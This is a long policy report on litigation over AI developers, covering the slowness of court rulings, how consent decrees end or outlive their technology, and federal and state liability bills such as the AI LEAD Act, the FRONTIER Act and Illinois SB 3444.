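The companies' broadest argument was that the structure of the Constitution leaves such disputes entirely to federal law. The Trump administration supports the companies and argues that Colorado can't apply its law to conduct in other states, according to Spencer Fane's *Climate Change on Trial* (2026). The Constitutional Accountability Center, which supports Boulder, replies that the Court has never held that the Constitution forbids state remedies for in-state injuries from interstate pollution.

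Several justices were skeptical of the companies, as Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. Justice Elena Kagan asked, "Where's the text for that, where's the support for that?" Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people often sue at home over conduct that affects many states. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Boulder's lawyer answered that the case was about deception, not emissions. According to Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box*, the justices also worried about almost unlimited litigation but had trouble distinguishing climate suits from those over tobacco and opioids.

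The Court may avoid the question. It can normally review a state case only after a final judgment, and this one has not reached trial. Boulder also says that it lacked standing to bring the case in federal court, according to Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority*. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil company stock, did not take part, so the Court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place without setting a national precedent.

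For AI developers, the court's reasoning will matter more than who wins. If the oil companies win because of the Clean Air Act, the decision will have little direct effect on AI, since Congress has passed no comparable statute for it. If they win because the Constitution bars state suits over harms that cross borders, AI developers will cite the decision against Florida and the nonprofits. Even then, suits over chatbots would be more likely to survive, because a family can identify the company, the conversation and the victim, while nobody can trace a Colorado wildfire to one company's oil.

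The oil companies have also invoked "foreign affairs" preemption, which the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) calls "controversial and mostly moribund". This doctrine is the main exception to the rule that a president needs Congress to override state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. If a president signed an agreement with China on how to control advanced AI, developers could argue that a state court's order interfered with it. The December 2025 executive order gives much weaker support for such an argument, because it sets domestic policy.

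## How fast do court-made rules arrive, and how long do they last?

Even a court with clear power over a developer may rule too late to matter. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and by mid-November 2026 no judge had decided whether that training was legal. A plaintiff can get a ruling within weeks by asking for an injunction before trial, but the most important such injunction in an AI case so far protected a developer from the government. Court orders often lose their effect once supervision ends, and some stay in force long after the product they describe has disappeared.

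### Three years without an answer

Delay can change who wins a case. In *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that an industry keeps growing while a case against it is pending, and that investors, workers and customers come to depend on it. Judges could decide most hard questions about AI either way, and he doubts that many would use that discretion to wreck a large part of the economy. The AI investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a country's output, between Sweden and Argentina.

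His main example is the *Times* case. In the first months of 2026, its docket grew from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert witness. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of that year. Docket entries measure paperwork rather than progress, but the court had not yet reached the central question of whether copying articles to train a model is fair use.

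Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan received motions for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI in September 2026. He has handled the case together with about a dozen similar ones since April 2025. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is entry 1,496 on the *Times* docket. The parties caused some of the delay. At their request, Stein moved the deadline for the last briefs from October 16 to November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). On November 6 he also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

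The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Copyright law sets minimum damages of $750 per work in most cases, so if the publishers proved infringement of every work and each counted separately, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe at least $8.1 billion. At the maximum of $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, they would owe about $1.6 trillion.

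The federal government has given Stein the kind of warning that Wilf-Townsend expects to sway judges. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that a ruling against training would hinder "American prosperity and economic mobility" and that rules making AI much harder to develop threaten national security. It cites a mathematical discovery by an OpenAI model and Anthropic's work on protein design, both of which came after the *Times* sued, as evidence of what AI can do for science.

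But growth can also make an industry easier to rule against. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings for authors would stop AI development, because companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay for the books they needed. Meta's size did not protect it in New Mexico, which sued the company in the same month that the *Times* sued OpenAI and had a jury verdict and a detailed court order within 32 months. The New Mexico judge refused the changes that would have interfered most with Meta's business, which suggests that Wilf-Townsend is right about orders that threaten a company's main product. An order to stop developing AI probably becomes harder to win every year, while outside testing becomes cheaper relative to a developer's revenue.

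Slow courts don't always favor AI companies. Wilf-Townsend points out that a hospital unsure who would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use it. He wants legislators to rely less on private lawsuits and more on agency rules, clear limits on liability and outside auditors. He also wants judges to decide sooner, with less evidence if necessary. But if Judge Mehta had written his remedy in the Google search case right after the 2023 trial, he would have missed the competition from generative AI.

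### Settlements that leave the question open

The largest payment by an AI developer so far did not resolve whether training on copyrighted work is legal. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In summer 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly obtained millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

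Developers learned from the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* not to use pirated books, but the settlement also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's view of training. Chhabria, a judge in the same federal district, had disagreed with that view two days after Alsup announced it. He thought training on copyrighted books would usually be illegal but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes that result to "poor lawyering".

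The settlement also shrank relative to Anthropic's revenue. When the company made the deal in September 2025, its revenue was between $4 billion and $9 billion a year, so the payment equaled two to five months of revenue. By the following spring, the company was taking in that much about every four weeks.

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use took six years. The information company Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using its legal summaries to train a competing search engine. Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. It lost its appeal in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The judges emphasized that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Because Ross had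 already closed its service, they could rule against it without disrupting an active business. Ross's closure also shows that the cost of a lawsuit can stop a small company years before a court decides whether it did anything wrong.

### Two rulings within a month

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how fast a court can move. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps defense contractors from using its products in military work. It made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the company had to challenge each in a different court.

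| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Request for early relief | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
| Later ruling | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) then made the protection permanent. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and that the government had no evidence the company would sabotage its models. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

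The appeals court in Washington weighed the harms very differently in April. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it set "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. The court agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), but took more than five months to reach one. In September it found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three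 major cases since 2018.

Speed therefore depends a good deal on which court hears the request, and also on what the plaintiff wants. Anthropic asked Judge Lin to restore the situation that had existed ten days before it sued, and could point to billions of dollars in revenue it stood to lose. People who want to stop a developer from building its next model are instead asking a judge to change the current situation based on a prediction.

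An early order can also produce evidence for a later one. When the government asked Lin to delay the permanent injunction by a week, she refused, partly because the government had obeyed the temporary injunction for five months without identifying any harm. Similarly, if a state won an early order requiring outside testing and the developer kept releasing models under it for six months, the developer would struggle to convince the judge that testing was ruinous.

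### How an order ends

Courts treat their supervision as temporary. In *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that a judge should release a school district from a desegregation decree if the district has obeyed it in good faith and removed the effects of past discrimination "to the extent practicable". Oklahoma City had bused pupils under a 1972 decree, but in 1985 it returned its youngest pupils to neighborhood schools, which made 11 of its 64 elementary schools more than 90% Black. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and would have kept the decree for as long as one-race schools were likely to return.

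A defendant can also ask a court to change an order without ending it. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), Boston's sheriff had agreed in a consent decree to a new jail with one inmate per cell, then wanted to put two in each because the number of inmates had grown. The Supreme Court held that he needed to show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that the new terms had to suit that change. But a party usually can't rely on a change it expected when it signed the decree. Every AI developer expects its models to improve, so unless a decree provides for its own revision, a judge could decide that better models are no reason to change it.

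*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for governments to end court decrees against them. In 2000, a federal judge found that Arizona spent too little on pupils learning English, and he later fined the state. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the lower courts had focused too much on whether Arizona had increased funding. It said they should have asked whether the state was still breaking the law, since it had meanwhile adopted a new teaching method. The majority worried that officials sometimes welcome decrees that bind their successors. Florida's prison director, for example, had welcomed the suit against him. This reasoning would help a company less, because a company has no voters or elected successors.

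Congress went further with the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. An order about prison conditions must now be no broader than necessary to correct a violation of federal rights. Two years after a judge issues one, the prison can ask the judge to end it, and the judge must do so unless there is written proof of a current violation. If the judge doesn't rule in time, normally within 30 days, the law suspends the order automatically. The Supreme Court upheld this automatic suspension in 2000. According to research by Margo Schlanger, the number of states with few or no prisoners under court orders more than doubled in the decade after 1995. Courts kept some power, since California's later population cap in *Brown v. Plata* met the act's requirements. But the act makes plaintiffs prove their case again every few years, which is expensive.

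The best evidence of what happens after court orders end comes from schools. In *Brown Fades* (2012), Sean Reardon and colleagues studied more than 200 medium-sized and large districts that courts released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. Segregation rose gradually after release, compared with the trend in districts still under court order, especially in the South, in elementary schools and where the order had worked best. Districts that wanted to abandon integration may have sought release sooner, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, the gradual rise suggests that many districts had complied because a judge was watching and had not adopted the policy as their own.

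If a judge required an AI developer to submit its models to outside testing for three years and every model passed, the developer could cite that record as proof that it no longer needed the order, even though the tests may have been the reason it was careful.

### When the government drops its own case

An order can also fail because the government that sought it stops supporting it. The Justice Department began investigating Minneapolis's police in 2021, after an officer murdered George Floyd. The city agreed to a consent decree in January 2025, two weeks before President Trump took office. In May, before a judge had approved the decree, the department asked him to dismiss the case, and he dismissed it within a week. The department also abandoned a proposed decree with Louisville. In April, it had joined Louisiana officials in ending a 1966 school desegregation case in Plaquemines Parish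 that had been dormant for decades.

The Minneapolis decree failed partly because it came late. In 2017, when the first Trump administration asked for more time to reconsider a police decree in Baltimore, the judge refused and approved the decree. Once a judge has approved a contested decree, the government can neglect to enforce it but usually needs the court's permission to end it. Minneapolis is still bound by a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, which a state court enforces.

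Agencies can abandon their own orders more easily than court orders because no judge has to agree. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers a tool for producing fake product reviews. The final order that December barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who had voted against the case, became chairman the next month. Such orders normally last 20 years, but the commission canceled this one after about a year, in December 2025, saying that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

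An order against an AI developer would be more likely to last if several parties could enforce it. A new attorney general in Florida could alone decide to drop the state's case against OpenAI. Meta's settlement has 52 attorneys general behind it, so a few elections are unlikely to leave no one to enforce it. Private plaintiffs can provide similar protection, since a change of government doesn't remove them from a case.

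### Orders that outlive the technology

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and keep an order in force until it no longer regulates anything important. In the late 1940s, federal courts made Hollywood's largest studios give up their movie theaters. The decrees remained in force until 2020, when studios were selling films directly to viewers over the internet. By 2018 the Justice Department had almost 1,300 old antitrust judgments on its books, some more than a century old, and it began asking judges to end those that no longer served a purpose. Since 1979 the department has generally limited new judgments to ten years.

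Ten years is a very long time in AI. Even a five-year order, like the one against Meta in New Mexico, would have to cover ten generations of models if a developer replaced its main model every six months. If the order listed specific tests and the parties needed a year to argue over each change, the tests would always be about two generations behind, and the developer could pass them without showing much about its current model.

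*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general legal principles last longer than rules about a particular technology, which are "bespoke but brittle". In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), for example, a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's car had collapsed, and New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who will use its product, even if they bought it from a dealer. That principle still applies, even though carmakers no longer use wheels like that.

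Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the common law. His evidence comes largely from fears that now look exaggerated, such as those about novels, comic books and video games. That evidence is less persuasive for a technology whose makers warn of catastrophe. Wilf-Townsend's objection also applies to his solution. A duty to take reasonable care can last a century, but a developer may wait years for a court to say what that duty requires of an AI model.

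An order can have some of the same durability if its terms don't depend on the current product.

| Term in an order | What happens when the developer replaces its models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run a named test on each model | The test may become too easy or irrelevant | The developer can comply without being careful |
| Prevent agents from breaking into outside computers | The goal still applies | Somebody has to detect the break-ins |
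| Report every break-in within 72 hours | The duty still applies | New kinds of incident may fall outside it |
| Review the list of tests every six months | The parties can replace old tests | Either side can stall, so the judge needs a deadline |

Goals and reporting duties go out of date most slowly, but a goal must be specific enough for a judge to tell whether a developer has met it. Keeping AI "aligned with human values" would never go out of date as a goal, but it is too vague for a judge to apply. Reports also help with review by showing the judge which failures the existing tests missed.

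Scheduled review works only if the court order specifies what happens when nobody acts. The Prison Litigation Reform Act lets orders end unless somebody proves they are still necessary, which risks ending them too early. Many old antitrust decrees continued unless somebody asked to end them, so they lasted for decades.

A judge could use both rules in one order against an AI developer. The ban on break-ins and the duty to report them would continue until the developer had met the goal for several years and shown that it would keep its safeguards without supervision. Each technical test would expire after a year unless the outside evaluator renewed or replaced it, and either side could ask the judge to review the evaluator's decision.

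## Do lawsuits move legislatures to act, or to shut the courts out?

A legislature can replace a court's rules with its own, and lawsuits have prompted legislatures both to help plaintiffs and to stop them. Suits over the schooling of disabled children led Congress to guarantee them an education, while suits against gun makers led it to protect the gun makers. After suits over vaccines, Congress limited such suits but created a fund for injured children. Proposals on AI include all of these approaches. By early December 2026, California had removed the liability shield from its bill, a proposed shield had stalled in Illinois, and Congress had enacted no law on AI liability or on preempting state AI rules.

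### Rulings that became statutes

In the early 1970s many American schools could legally turn away disabled children. Pennsylvania let its schools exclude any child whom a psychologist judged "uneducable and untrainable". A parents' association sued, and in *PARC v. Pennsylvania* (1971) the state agreed to give all children with intellectual disabilities a free education suited to their abilities. A year later, in *Mills v. Board of Education*, a federal judge gave similar rights to all disabled children in Washington, D.C. The school board said it lacked the money, but the judge replied that a shortage could not fall more heavily on disabled children than on others.

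Congress passed the Education for All Handicapped Children Act in 1975, after finding that schools were excluding a million disabled children entirely. The evidence that litigation helped cause the act is unusually good. Committee reports in both chambers traced it to the two cases, as the Supreme Court noted in *Board of Education v. Rowley* (1982), and Congress copied the hearings that both courts had required before a school could exclude a child. The rulings also gave states a reason to ask Congress for help with the cost, because judges could now make them educate these children. The act promised grants of up to 40% of average spending per pupil for each disabled child, though Congress has usually paid less than half of that. In 1977, Congress also wrote much of the Flannery decree on toxic water pollution into statute.

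India's parliament took much longer to act. In 1992 a group of men raped Bhanwari Devi, a social worker in Rajasthan who had tried to stop a child marriage. Women's groups petitioned the Supreme Court, which held in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997) that the constitution protects women from sexual harassment at work. No statute covered the subject, so the judges wrote guidelines that would bind employers until parliament acted. The guidelines required every workplace to have a complaints committee headed by a woman, with women making up at least half its members and at least one person from outside.

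Parliament passed a statute in 2013. The court clearly influenced its content, since the statute kept the committees and the bill's official statement of purpose cited *Vishaka*. Politics had more to do with the timing. The upper house approved the bill two months after the rape and murder of a student in Delhi had set off national protests. Many employers had ignored the guidelines before the statute passed, and the existence of guidelines may even have made a statute seem less urgent.

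### A fund in exchange for protection

Between 1978 and 1981, parents filed only nine suits against American makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, often claiming that the vaccine had caused brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

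The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a program that compensates families without requiring them to prove that a vaccine was defective or its maker careless. If a listed injury appears within a set time after a dose, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which total more than $5 billion. In return, families must apply to the program before they can sue, and under *Bruesewitz* they can't sue over a vaccine's design. Doctors must also report certain reactions to a national database. In 1999 those reports helped regulators discover that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction, and its maker withdrew it.

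Lawsuits caused this statute by nearly ending the supply of a vaccine that almost every child received. But later research suggests that the vaccine had not caused most of the brain damage in dispute. A wave of suits can therefore move a legislature to act even when the science behind them is weak. The program also has problems. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit on awards for a death or for pain and suffering, and the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom found in 2015 that claims often took years to resolve.

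A similar fund for AI could compensate people for common injuries if experts could agree which ones chatbots cause. It would be much less useful after a catastrophe. A tax of $1 a year on each of a billion users would raise $50 billion in 50 years, enough to cover 5% of a $1 trillion loss.

### Suits that Congress limited or barred

In 1999 companies feared that older software would read the year 2000 as 1900 and fail. Plaintiffs had filed only a few dozen suits, but witnesses warned Congress that the legal bill could reach $1 trillion. The Y2K Act made most plaintiffs wait up to 90 days so that the company could fix the fault, and it limited punitive damages against small businesses. It did not apply to injury claims or to failures after 2002. Congress was reacting more to predicted lawsuits than to actual ones. Because most computers kept working, nobody learned how well the act would have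 handled a large number of suits.

Gun makers received broader and permanent protection. From 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued them over the cost of gun violence. Most of these suits did badly in court, but they were expensive to fight, and in 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to change how it designed and sold its guns. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, citing the lawsuits in the text as its reason. The act bars most suits that blame a manufacturer or dealer for a crime committed with a gun, and it required judges to dismiss those already under way. It did not create a fund for victims or give regulators new data.

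The act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington under Connecticut's unfair trade law, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. A state could try the same approach if Congress gave AI developers a shield with a similar exception.

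Politics probably explains these outcomes better than the merits of the suits. States and parents both wanted federal money for special education. Vaccine makers could threaten to stop producing vaccines the government needed, but injured children's parents had organized well enough to bargain. Gun makers had a powerful lobby, and their opponents in Congress were too few to demand anything in return. AI developers have money and a product the government wants, and they face bereaved parents whom both parties are eager to help. But a handful of cases can't establish a rule, especially since many waves of litigation produce no statute.

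### A federal right to sue

The AI LEAD Act would write plaintiffs' early successes into federal law by classifying AI systems as products, which Judge Conway did only provisionally in the Character Technologies case. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Durbin had previewed it at a hearing where three parents described harm to their children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. All three had sued chatbot companies, so some of the bill's most persuasive witnesses came from the lawsuits.

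Under the bill, a developer could be liable for a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. PolicyRisk explains that a court could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself, which resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for chatbots. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue, and the bill would cover harm that occurred before it passed, according to National Law Review. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Families could therefore keep using state laws that gave them more protection.

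The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which supports people suing technology companies, endorsed the bill. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became sponsors in March 2026, bringing the total to four. That is still few for a bill that would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Durbin is retiring in January.

### Overriding the states

Early attempts at preemption offered the public almost nothing in return. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. According to an analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee, this would have blocked wrongful death and product liability cases as well as state regulation. The Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed.

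Preempting state AI statutes doesn't have to weaken tort law. The model bill in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined a three-year pause on state AI rules with stronger support for the common law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which paired federal safety rules with three years of preemption. Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought its preemption was so broad that it made the bill harmful overall.

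The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It now has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backs the new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and says that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

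States could no longer impose new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce laws that protect children and general laws that do not single out AI developers. A family could therefore still sue for negligence, and Florida could still accuse OpenAI of deception.

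It is less certain what a state judge could order afterward. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) forbids states to enforce "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that creates new duties in those areas. Judges could most easily enforce orders that require a developer to allow outside testing and report incidents. A company could argue that such an injunction is a forbidden "order", and the state would answer that the injunction only enforces a general law. Congress could prevent years of argument by adding a sentence on court orders.

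In return, the bill would give federal courts much more to enforce. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. If the official missed a deadline, a plaintiff with standing could ask a judge to enforce it. State attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue over violations of the bill's reporting and audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

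The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer disobeyed, a judge would have to order compliance without requiring proof of irreparable harm. But suspension is discretionary (the secretary "may" order it), so a private plaintiff could not force the government to use the power.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the vaccine bargain than to the gun law, but it would give developers uniform rules instead of immunity and would not create a fund for victims. The licensed auditors who assess the largest developers would be almost immune from suits over a catastrophe, even if they had approved the precautions that failed. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection could bring more auditors into a small market, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

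Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. But its effect on the courts would depend largely on whether injured people, or only a federal agency, could sue to enforce its duty of care.

### Shields for developers

In March 2025, California's SB 813 offered developers immunity from liability for harm caused by AI systems that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the sponsor had weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

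The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 does not shield developers from liability. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for approving outside auditors, but no developer has to hire one. If somebody sues, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Negligence law already treats industry standards in much the same way, and a bad audit could help the plaintiff.

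Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, sponsored SB 813. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which describes a slightly earlier version of the bill.

Illinois considered the clearest liability shield for AI catastrophes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead have met those conditions by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules.

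Suppose a careless developer's model injured 99 people and a jury awarded each of them $5 million. The developer would owe $495 million, but if the model had injured one more person, the shield would have applied and the developer would have owed nothing.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes Weil calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when an activity is very dangerous, whereas this bill would have made victims prove intent or recklessness.

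On May 22, SB 3444 went back to the committee that assigns bills, and it lapses when the current legislature ends in January. In July, Illinois instead enacted an audit requirement, the first in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would override that requirement.

| Proposal | Effect on lawsuits | Main supporters | Status in early December 2026 |
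|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Creates a federal right to sue | Durbin, Hawley and two other senators | Pending in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Keeps general tort law but may block some state court orders | Three House members from each party | Pending in House committees |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Depends on who can enforce the duty of care | Senate negotiators | Not enacted |
| California SB 813 | Lets a court consider an audit as evidence | Fathom and AI safety groups | Law since September, without a shield |
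| Illinois SB 3444 | Would end most suits over catastrophes | OpenAI | Stalled since May |

### What may change in January 2027

Any federal bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They could easily keep a broad ban on state AI laws from reaching the president. Passing their own bill would be harder, because they would need some Republican senators to end a filibuster and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

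A compromise like the FRONTIER Act therefore looks more likely than broad immunity or a strong new right to sue. Trump wants fewer state rules and many Democrats want federal safety requirements, so each side has something to trade. Developers may also prefer a federal statute to a series of lawsuits. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for government power to block unsafe ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

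Even so, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), McDaniel cautioned in September that legislation might not come quickly. The new majority's committees can act faster by subpoenaing companies, which doesn't require the president's consent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do so. Documents that Congress obtained this way could help plaintiffs who had not yet reached discovery.

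### Does litigation bypass voters?

Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, law professors who had once brought environmental suits, think court supervision damages democracy. In *Democracy by Decree* (2003), they argue that consent decrees move policy from elected officials to a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers, court appointees and administrators who negotiate in private. A new mayor is bound by the previous mayor's promises, whatever the voters want.

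One of Sandler and Schoenbrod's main examples is a lawsuit over the 1975 special education act. Congress gave disabled children a right to schooling but left states and cities to find most of the money. When New York City fell behind, advocates sued in 1979, and the city was still under court supervision when the book came out. City officials took the blame for the cost of a right that members of Congress had taken credit for. Sandler and Schoenbrod wanted judges to enforce only what the law requires and let new officials change how they meet those requirements. A 2005 bill in Congress would have let state and local officials ask to end a decree after four years or a change of administration, but it never passed.

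Defenders of the courts reply that judges in these cases enforce laws that elected legislators or the framers of a constitution have already made, and that they do so for people politicians can safely ignore. The children schools excluded in 1970 could not vote, and their parents were a small minority in any district. This is a good defense of an order to admit those children, but a weaker one of a long decree whose details no law requires.

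The objection about secret bargaining applies quite well to the Meta settlement. Lawyers for the company and 52 attorneys general chose a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, and no legislature voted on it. But voters elect most attorneys general, and a state legislature could still set a stricter limit where federal law allows. Litigation also doesn't always let legislators avoid blame. After Judge Biedscheid refused to order strict age verification, New Mexico's attorney general asked the legislature for it.

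Legislatures can override tort rulings more easily than constitutional ones. They can't repeal a ruling like *Brown* with an ordinary statute, but Congress used one to end most suits against gun makers. If judges impose duties on AI developers that the public dislikes, lawmakers can repeal those duties. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) favors having Congress set clear rules first, because judges may lack the expertise and states may reach different answers. But it accepts that without such rules, cases like the one against Character Technologies will probably determine how the country handles harm from AI.

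Companies are usually better placed than the people they might injure to seek a statute overriding a court ruling. Passing a statute takes money, time and allies, and a ruling can stand for years because legislators can't agree on a replacement. OpenAI could support a liability shield in Illinois before any catastrophe had happened, when the people who would have lost their right to compensation couldn't have known they would be injured.
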